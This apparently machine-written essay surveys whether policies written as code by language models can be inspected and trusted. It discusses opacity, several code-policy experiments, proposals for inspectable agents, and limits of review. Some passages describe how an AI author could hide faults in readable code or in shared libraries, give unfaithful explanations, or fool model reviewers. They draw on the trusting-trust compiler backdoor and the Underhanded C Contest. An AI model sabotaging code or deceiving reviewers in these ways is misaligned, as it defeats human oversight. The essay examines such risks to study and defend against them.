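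A variable name like "pole velocity" also helps a reader, but the reader still has to check that the variable holds that quantity. For example, whether PolicySmith's caching rule contains a mistake depends on whether its variable "ages" really holds ages. Names and comments also affect how language models judge code. Simões and Venson had nine models rate the readability of 12 Java classes before and after removing comments or replacing names with obscure ones. Every model's ratings changed, and they diverged from those of an older classifier based on human judgments, which had largely agreed with the models on the original code. Without new human ratings, it is unclear whether the models noticed real problems that the classifier missed or gave names and comments too much weight.

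An easy precaution is to delete a policy's comments after the final revision and have a model write new ones from the finished code. Tests can then check any comments that make definite claims. If a comment says that the paddle moves down when the ball is below it, running the policy on a single game state is enough to check it.

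## Does code written by an opaque model inherit its opacity?

A policy may be 20 lines of clear Python, but the language model that wrote it has billions of weights that nobody can read. *TokenScope* (2026), on explaining the output of code models, notes that researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular token (a word or part of one). How much this matters for the policy depends on what someone wants to know. Three things can be hidden:

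- how the program produces its actions
- why the model wrote it that way
- whether its author deserves trust, since an author can plant faults on purpose

Hennes and colleagues call their game-playing programs "fully interpretable" because they consist of commented source code. This claim concerns how the programs produce their actions. *Position Paper* (2025), on programming-language techniques for generated code, argues that opaque generation makes the root causes of errors almost impossible to determine. That may be true of the model's reasons for making an error, but it is often possible to work out why the program fails. In Kumar's cube-stacking experiment, one cause of failure was a wrong minus sign, which a reader could find in the code without knowing why the model wrote it.

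### What philosophers mean by opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who studied computer simulations, called a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. In the case of Weng's walking robot, a reader can know all the elements if only the main stages count (proposing corrections, simulating each one and applying the best), but nobody could check them all if every simulated step counts. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

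Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program, and a person can have any of them without the others.

| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | Example from code policies |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | The SparseMaze program uses breadth-first search |
| Structural | How the code carries it out | Which lines maintain the queue of squares |
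| Run | What happened in one run, including the data and hardware | Which grasp the planner returned at step 40 |

Having the source code doesn't guarantee any of these. Creel's example is genetic programming, which swaps and mutates pieces of programs at random. The resulting program can be so long and unintuitive that people who have all the code still don't know what algorithm it contains. Language models reduce this problem because they often use methods that programmers recognize, but their programs can still be too long to understand. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes its predictors as interpretable, although one of its chess models can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code.

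Creel's three kinds of transparency mostly concern how a program works. Lipton adds algorithmic transparency, which concerns the learning process and so comes closer to explaining why the program has its form. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a single solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for a language model revising Python. Burrell (2016) attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between high-dimensional optimization and human-scale reasoning. Burrell treats deliberate secrecy as a separate source of opacity, which is relevant to trust.

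### Why the code can be clearer than its author

A frozen program's actions depend only on its text, its inputs and the software that runs it. Anyone can test it or compare two versions line by line without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. A frozen neural network is just as fixed, and Duede (2022) notes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that all of its weights are open to inspection. The advantage of short code is that people can reason about its behavior on many inputs at once.

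The falling-film controller that Garnier and colleagues published is short enough to analyze by hand. It reduces the wave near each jet to one number, σ, and gives the first jet a target of about −0.348σ + 0.026. Targets between −0.05 and 0.05 count as zero. Two lines of algebra show that the first jet's target is zero for every wave with σ between about −0.07 and 0.22. This result covers infinitely many possible waves and holds regardless of who or what wrote the formula.

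Duede argues more generally that an opaque system can suggest an idea without serving as evidence for it. In one example, mathematicians trained a network to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so the two were probably connected. The mathematicians measured which inputs affected the predictions most, narrowed them down to three and formulated their own conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture doesn't rely on the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken the proof.

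A policy gets the same benefit only if someone supplies evidence beyond its score. Otherwise, the case for the program, as for a neural network, is that it has done well so far. Duede says this kind of support usually falls short of the standard in most sciences.

Human authors are opaque too. Lipton points out that people have none of the forms of transparency that researchers ask of models, and engineers still use code from colleagues whose brains they can't inspect. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists relied on simulations that were inscrutable in practice. These comparisons are good evidence that an opaque author is not enough reason to reject a program. But *Code Is Cheap*, an essay from the web-programming project htmx, points out that a programmer who writes code by hand usually understands it by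 the end. Generated code can arrive without anyone having understood it, so someone then has to gain that understanding by reading it.

### Numbers that survived because they scored well

A search keeps a constant because it raised the score. An engineer would also want to know why it raised the score, in order to predict when the constant will stop working. For instance, the threshold of 432 in Codex's Breakout program would have to change in a game with a different first wall of bricks.

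Many constants have no such explanation. In the turbulent-channel controller by Garnier and colleagues, the weights on two flow readings are −0.263671875 and 0.2109375. Apart from the sign, these are exactly 0.625 and 0.5, each multiplied by three-quarters three times. The agent may have scaled down two round numbers until the score stopped improving. That would explain how the agent arrived at the weights, but not why they suit this flow.

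Their controller for a cylinder with jets multiplies the sensor readings by a list of fitted weights, which the pseudocode calls a "learned vector", and adds up the results. A layer of a neural network does much the same before passing its output through a further function. The controller still satisfies the ban on opaque learned policies, presumably because a weighted sum is easy to inspect.

A plausible reason for a branch can also turn out not to matter much. For example, Codex's Breakout program faded its loop-breaking offset only after the first wall was gone, which seemed sensible. *Learning Beyond Gradients* reports that the image-based version reached the maximum score after Codex lowered the threshold so that the rule applied throughout the game. At least in that version, the program didn't need to wait.

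Programmers call a local fix that works for no principled reason a kludge. Creel describes how kludges pile up in climate models as people add new parts, until the code no longer follows the tidy algorithm it seems to contain. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to poor software engineering rather than the limits of the human mind. If that is right, simplifying evolved policies and documenting each change should recover some of the lost understanding, but these steps can't explain a constant if nobody has found a reason for it.

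*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) warns that a model can write correct code by relying on accidental patterns in its input, and that accuracy scores don't reveal this. A correct program stays correct regardless of what led to it, so the problem matters mainly for the next program the same model writes.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, a set of notes on software development, suggests asking a language model to explain any complex code it writes, perhaps as a fairy tale. The explanation may mix statements about the code with statements about the model. An engineer can check the statement "The delay gives the wave time to reach the jet" by measuring the wave's speed. But nothing in the program can confirm "I chose 11 steps because I had estimated the wave's speed", which is about how the model arrived at the number.

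An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that language models lack insight into their own machinery. If so, a stated reason may be a plausible story that the model composed afterward. Lipton similarly says that people's explanations are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached a decision but can still be useful. Likewise, an explanation of the 11-step delay could be physically sound even if it is unfaithful.

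None of the code-policy experiments described so far tests whether the agents' explanations are faithful, though this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could add a suggestion, such as aiming four pixels higher, to the log of a failed Pong game and give other copies of the agent the same log without it. If only the agents that saw the suggestion made the change, but they attributed it to their own analysis of the ball's path, their explanations would be unfaithful.

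The search log is better evidence than the model's explanation. Weng's records list the score after each change, so a reader can see what effect a new rule had and why the agent kept it, but not where the idea came from.

### Code written to look harmless

Reading source code is also a limited defense against an author who wants to deceive. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes an attack on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run:

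1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. Translate this compiler once and install the result. Then delete both changes from the source.

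The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one still adds the password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they can't trust. But the attack can leave traces elsewhere. *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, says that Thompson really carried out the attack and that someone noticed it because the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. A comment in an annotated edition of the lecture points to a countermeasure, which is to build the compiler from its source with an unrelated compiler and check whether the results match.

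A policy's source code is only part of the code that runs. A coding agent that can edit shared functions or installed libraries could put a harmful change there and leave the policy file clean. A reviewer should therefore run the policy with a fresh copy of the surrounding software.

An author can also hide a fault in readable code. In the Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, programmers tried to write code that looks innocent to a reviewer but does something harmful. One year, the task was to black out part of an image while secretly leaking what was there. The winning program replaced every digit of a pixel's brightness with a zero, so 234 became 000 and 8 became 0. Both appear black, but the number of zeros in the file still distinguishes pixels that were bright from those that were dark.

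Such tricks are easy to hide in evolved policies, because readers already expect numbers that nobody can explain. A threshold that makes a robot fail in one rare situation would look like any other tuned threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote exploits that passed an automatic check when Gallego asked for them, but none of the code-policy studies described so far reports a model sabotaging a policy without being asked.

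### What Rice's theorem rules out

Automatic analysis also has a limit. By Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's behavior, as opposed to its text, has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none do.

Suppose someone claims to have a checker that decides whether any lunar lander policy will ever fire its main engine. Take any calculation P and write this policy:

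```
run P
fire main engine
```

A policy could run any calculation P and fire the engine only if P finishes. A checker that could tell, for every policy, whether it ever fires the engine could therefore tell whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out proving facts about a particular program. It also doesn't apply to a class of programs that always finish and have a finite number of possible inputs, because a computer could in principle try every input. That may take far too long. If the CartPole rule read four 64-bit numbers, it would have 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, so algebra is more useful there. Karel's "while" loops can run forever, but a finite grid and a finite program have a finite number of combined states, so a checker can detect an endless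 loop by looking for a repeated state.

An ordinary neural network of fixed size always finishes running, whereas a Python program can loop forever, so Rice's theorem is no reason to prefer code. A practical solution is to accept only programs that a checker can prove safe, although this also rejects some safe ones. The Linux kernel's verifier, which checked Dwivedula and colleagues' congestion-control rules, works this way.

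### A frozen controller

A reader can see how the falling-film controller works and the reason for most of its structure. The program measures the shape of a wave, waits for the wave to travel and pushes against it. Garnier and colleagues caution against reading the coefficients as a physical model, and a closer look supports them.

The first jet doesn't respond to σ between −0.07 and 0.22. This range is lopsided because of the small constant push of 0.026, and Garnier and colleagues don't explain why the jet should respond to dips so much sooner than to bumps. The factor for a jet's position is just as puzzling. With five jets, each responds 5 percent less than the one before, perhaps because earlier jets have already weakened the wave. But with ten jets, each responds 3 percent more, which doesn't fit that explanation.

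Even the claim that the wave's shape matters most depends on how one writes the formula. Simple algebra turns it into

σ = average + 0.12 · first + 0.92 · middle − 1.27 · last − 0.77

where the terms are flow readings from the same window. Apart from rounding, this version produces identical actions, but it doesn't mention slope or curvature, and its largest weight is on the last reading. Lipton gives a similar warning about linear models, in which the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk can change sign depending on which other factors the model includes.

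The formula leaves little room for hidden behavior. The program limits each jet's target to between −1 and 1 and moves the jet only 16 percent of the way toward it at each step. If the jets start within those limits, they can never exceed them, and no jet can change by more than 0.32 in one step. This holds even if the program's author was malicious. The same two lines of code would put these limits on a neural network's output.

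### A policy that keeps changing

Weng proposes that coding agents should keep maintaining robot policies, using new sensor data and videos of failures to revise the code. The current version of such a policy could be as readable as the falling-film controller. But people could predict how later versions would behave only by predicting what the model would write, so a policy maintained this way does inherit the model's opacity.

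Weng lists several ways this could go wrong. A new rule may fix one failure and break something that used to work, or a policy may exploit a test that is too narrow. Rules may also pile up until even the agent can't maintain them. Weng uses "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent rules, states and tests that the agent has to consider in an update. By this measure, 80 lines that all affect one another can be worse than 500 lines in clear modules.

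Weng expects stronger models to handle more coupling complexity. This would help with maintenance but could make the policy harder to inspect, because an agent might keep a program working long after people have stopped understanding it.

Saved tests and replays can show whether old abilities have survived an update, and comparing versions shows which lines changed. If someone reviews every update before it runs, the policy becomes a series of frozen programs, and the arguments for frozen code apply again. But the policy then adapts more slowly, and the reviewer has a lot to read. *Let's say farewell to human readable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects people to rely on trusted AI tools to establish that code is correct and safe. That would spare people the reading, but they would need a reason to trust the tools.

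### What each remedy can reveal

| Remedy | How the program works | Why it has this form | Whether to trust the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted language | Leaves fewer kinds of instruction to understand | Doesn't explain the numbers | Leaves fewer places to hide something |
| Ablation (removing parts one at a time) | Shows which parts matter in the tested conditions | Shows what a part contributes, but not why its exact value is right | Can remove a dormant trigger, but not a fault inside a useful part |
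| Independent review | Helps if the code is short enough to follow | Can test a proposed reason, but can't recover the model's own | Can catch deliberate faults, though skilled authors can fool reviewers |
| Proof | Gives certainty about one stated property | Explains nothing | Makes the author irrelevant for that property |

Proof is the strongest of these remedies and also the narrowest. It guarantees that the jets' actions stay within their limits, but a controller could obey those limits and still make the waves worse. Proving that the film becomes flat would require a model of the liquid, and the proof would be reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate.

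A copy of the model that wrote a policy is a poor choice to review it, because it may miss the same mistakes. A different model is probably better, but it may have learned from much of the same code. Similarly, the countermeasure to Thompson's attack needs an unrelated compiler, because a related one might contain the same backdoor.

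## Can model-written code scale to inspectable autonomous agents?

The falling-film controller is easy to inspect partly because it does one small job. Several researchers want to use the same approach to build autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. An opaque model would write the agent's code, people would inspect it, and only the inspected code would run. The model would take no part in the agent's decisions, and every later change to the code would have to pass the same inspection.

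The forum post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* argues that people can usually trust an AI system's answer only if they can check it, understand the model or rely on the training process. A readable program would give them another option. For example, a language model could write a medical expert system, a program made of explicit rules, and someone might then verify that no input leads it to recommend homeopathy. Testing can't establish this for a neural network, because nobody can try every input.

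Many people doubt that a readable program could do a job as complicated as a chief executive's. The post replies that a full explanation of a neural network that does the job would amount to a readable program, so if no such program exists, nobody can fully explain the network either. This is a good reply to people who expect interpretability research to succeed completely. It is weaker against those who hope only for partial explanations, because a partial explanation of a working network is still useful, while a program that does half the job can't replace the network.

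In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon call their version "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone reviews before accepting it. Language models would build the agent through many such changes, with small neural networks wherever plain code isn't enough. The powerful model that writes the code would stay confined to a laboratory. Segerie and Gédéon assume this model won't deceive its reviewers in ways they can't detect.

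*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) argues for treating AI as ordinary software, mainly for the sake of accountability. If a social network's code contained a line that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the people who approved it, but when a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, published by their company, Conjecture, says that systems built without big black boxes will intentionally be less powerful than superintelligence.

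### Cheaper maintenance

Weng argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that the many expert systems engineers built before neural networks took over failed because they were too hard to maintain. Someone would add a rule to fix one case, the rule would break another, and after enough repairs nobody dared to delete anything. On this view, the rules may have been good enough, but keeping them working took more work than people could manage. A coding agent can reread the failures, edit the rules and rerun the old tests with much less human work.

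Weng's programs support part of this argument. Besides the Breakout and Ant programs, the agent wrote a controller for HalfCheetah that averaged 11,837 over five episodes, in the usual range for neural agents. But each program handled a single task whose rules never changed, so the results are better evidence that agents can build such programs than that they can maintain them for years.

Segerie and Gédéon point out that the rating of the chess engine Stockfish rose from 2,748 to 3,528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. A program can therefore become far stronger than any human player without becoming much longer. However, people wrote that code, and chess has simple rules and a clear score. In 2020, Stockfish 12 also added a small neural network to judge positions and became stronger still.

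### A code-only policy against GPT-5.2

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, tested whether a cheap model could write programs that play as well as a much stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a Python policy for each of 16 one-player text games, including 2048 and blackjack. The search gave each version the score

H = 0 after an illegal move, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 · r

where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. A program that plays legally and earns nothing still gets 0.5, so the search has a reason to learn the rules first. It keeps a tree of versions and usually revises one that has scored well or has had few revisions. The programs took 89 rounds on average.

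The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.635 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports 0.833 for Gemini 3 Flash. Against GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, the programs won three games, tied eight and lost five, so their higher average comes from larger margins in the games they won. Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high reasoning only five times per game, and the gap of 0.026 could easily be due to chance. It is fair to call the two about equal, and newer models would probably raise both scores.

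The difference in running cost is much clearer. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while running the two GPT-5.2 settings on the test games cost about $640 in total. These figures leave out the cost of writing the programs. The comparison also covers only reward and cost, so it doesn't show whether people could follow the code.

Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this experiment because playing them well requires reasoning about the opponent, which often takes search during play. For those games they used a hybrid in which the language model proposes moves and generated code rejects illegal ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash with this check beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 games. But the hybrid is a poor example of an inspectable agent because its strategy remains in the language model. Fixed programs can handle opponents in some games, as the poker and MicroRTS programs did,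 so code policies are not limited to single-player games.

### Writing the rules and leaving the moves to search

A code world model is a program that simulates a game. The language model writes the rules as code, and an ordinary search algorithm uses them to choose moves. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* describes an early version for 18 environments. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the method to two-player games and hidden information:

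1. Play five games with random moves and record them.
2. Give Gemini 2.5 Pro the records and the rules in English. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, detect the end of the game and award points.
3. Turn every recorded move into a test of whether the simulator predicts what actually happened. Send failures back to the model until the code passes every test or the budget runs out.
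4. During play, run Monte Carlo tree search on the simulator. Each simulation follows promising or little-tried moves to a new position, estimates its value, often by playing random moves to the end, and credits the result to the moves that led there. After 1,000 simulations, the agent plays the move that the search favors.

In games with hidden cards, the model also writes a function that guesses what the agent can't see, and tests check that each guess is consistent with what the agent has seen.

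The agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten games were new, so Gemini could not have seen them in training. In the five games without hidden information, the agent also played about as well as a version that ran the same search on the game's real code. Gin rummy, with its complicated scoring, was too hard to simulate accurately, and after 500 model calls the code still got more than a fifth of its test transitions wrong. The agent did well at gin rummy anyway, mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

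This design keeps the rules, the goal and the search separate, so a reader can compare the simulator with a rule book and see exactly what earns points. Predicting a move is still impractical, as with Weng's walking robot, because the move depends on a thousand simulated games.

Model-written code can also pass its tests while missing a rule that affects who wins. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 write a simulator for a small board game from rules that omitted a tiebreak. The tiebreak decides about half of the games between competent players but occurs in 2.5 percent of games under random play. A simulator without it can pass every test and get over 98 percent of the positions in its own search right. Against an opponent that used the true rules, search with the faulty simulator won 40.4 percent of games, compared with 49.5 percent for search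 with the correct one.

The chance that N random test games all miss a rule is

(1 − p)^N

where p is the share of random games that trigger it. With p at 2.5 percent, 20 games miss the rule 60 percent of the time and 100 games miss it 8 percent of the time. Rarer rules need far more games. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed as a trap, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault. Reading the code could also help here, because someone with the full rule book could notice that a rule is missing without playing at all.

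### Coupling complexity

Simulating a board game takes a modest amount of code, but an agent that works in many situations would probably need much more. Agents' ability to maintain that code would depend less on its length than on its coupling complexity. By Weng's measure of this complexity, 80 tightly coupled lines can be worse than 500 lines in clear modules.

Suppose the 500 lines form 25 modules of 20 lines each. Someone who changes one line has to consider the other 19 in its module and what the rest of the program relies on that module to do. In the tangled policy, they have to consider all 79 other lines, and go through them again for a second change.

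Weng expects that a program will stay manageable only if the agent regularly folds old patches into simpler rules. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, provide evidence on how well agents do this. They gave 15 models 36 software problems whose requirements grew in three to eight stages, so each agent had to keep extending its own code. One of their measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass of

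number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each, their combined mass is 120, so erosion is 200 / 320, or 62.5 percent.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs, and redundant code increased in about as many. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-maintained Python projects, which also deteriorated more slowly. Asking for better code improved the first version but did not slow the decline. No model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of the stages, and its code was the least eroded.

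These results suggest that coding agents have not yet solved maintenance. However, the agents were working on general software and never saw the tests, whereas an agent improving a game policy can measure its score after every edit. Weng's requirement to simplify the code after each new best score might also help. But game programs have deteriorated in a similar way. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models revised competing game programs for 15 rounds, and the code became increasingly messy and redundant. Those models also lost every round to an expert human's program. Newer models have since ranked first in several programming contests, but no one has shown that the tidiness of their code has improved as quickly as their skill at the game.

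### Images and conversation

Some tasks may have no short program. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. Segerie and Gédéon tried a compromise on one class of flower. They trained tiny networks to recognize petals, disks, leaves and stems, then combined the results according to a readable plan of the flower's parts. The system was right 76 percent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 percent, compared with 92 percent for a single small network. They could replace the petal network with another without a noticeable loss, which is encouraging for modular design, but separating the parts lowered accuracy by 16 points even on this simple task.

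Larger hybrids, such as RHO's frozen robot repository, still depend on big vision networks that nobody can read. A commenter on *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* suggests shrinking the neural part instead of removing it. In chess, for example, a language model could write 1,000 small functions that detect features such as a pair of bishops, and a network could then judge positions from those features. The network could probably be smaller, so there would be less to explain.

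Open-ended language is at least as difficult. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games that players win through free conversation, such as Mafia, in which players try to identify the liars. A program for Mafia would have to interpret almost any sentence. It could call a language model to do so, but the model's interpretation of an accusation might then determine the program's vote.

### Too much code to read

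Segerie and Gédéon estimate how large a program with a person's knowledge might be. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million, and at ten lines per concept the program would have 100 million lines, roughly the size of macOS. They present this as a sign that such a program is feasible. But a person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than three years to read it all, and agents could rewrite much of it in that time.

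Programs become hard to understand long before they reach that size. Leahy and Alfour retell a former employee's account of the Oracle database, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, and where changing one line can break thousands of tests. They use the story to argue that neural networks are even worse, since engineers can't test each part separately.

Well-designed modules could reduce how much code a reviewer has to read. For example, every command to a robot's motors could pass through a short piece of code that enforces a speed limit, like the limits in the falling-film controller. A reviewer could check that code thoroughly and leave the rest to others. The limit would prevent dangerous speeds, but the robot could still deliver medicine to the wrong patient.

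The remaining option is to have language models review the code for people. Segerie and Gédéon expect to need this, along with extensive tests and simulations, because the code might be huge. This approach relies on the reviewing model to find faults in a program too large for a person to review, report them honestly, and not share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 10 percent do.

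Relying on a model to review the code also weakens the original proposal, which appealed to people because they would not have to trust an opaque model. It does so less when the reviewing model supplies evidence that people can check. For example, if the model finds an input that makes the robot drop a cup, a person can run the program on that input and see the failure. But people have to rely on the model's past accuracy if it reports only that the code is safe.

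In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a solution for the second case. A person writes a formal specification, and a model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small checker, about 300 lines of Python by Tegmark's estimate, then verifies the proof, so nobody has to read the program or trust the model that wrote it. In experiments he describes, models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Newer models would probably do better.

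The specification still has to be right, and it may be hard to write. "Never exceed this speed" is easy to formalize, but "deliver the medicine to the right patient" requires defining what counts as recognizing a patient from a camera image.

### Measuring whether inspection scales

Segerie and Gédéon list questions that experiments could settle, including whether people can understand the separate parts of such a system and whether its code stays maintainable. The tests below would use measurements to address these and related questions.

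| What to measure | How to measure it | Result that would favor the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Review time against program size | Plant similar faults in programs with equal returns but different lengths, and time reviewers until they find 90 percent | Time grows no faster than length |
| Program size against performance | Record the shortest program an agent can write at each level of return | Length levels off, as it did for early Stockfish |
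| Maintenance | Change the task 50 times, recording erosion and broken abilities after each update | Neither keeps rising |
| Modularity | Replace one module with another that has the same specification | The rest works without changes |
| Review by models | Hide faults in programs of increasing size, and require the reviewer to supply inputs that trigger them | The detection rate holds steady |

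The first test keeps performance fixed because longer programs often do harder jobs, which could make them slower to review regardless of their length. The reviewers should also predict what the program will do in unfamiliar states, since they may be able to find planted faults by understanding only the code around them.

The first two measurements together would show how review time grows as agents improve. Suppose a simple agent needs 1,000 lines of code and a better one needs 64,000, which is six doublings in length. If review time doubles with each doubling in length, a review that takes one day for the simple agent would take 64 days for the better one. If review time grows 2.5-fold with each doubling, it would take 244 days.
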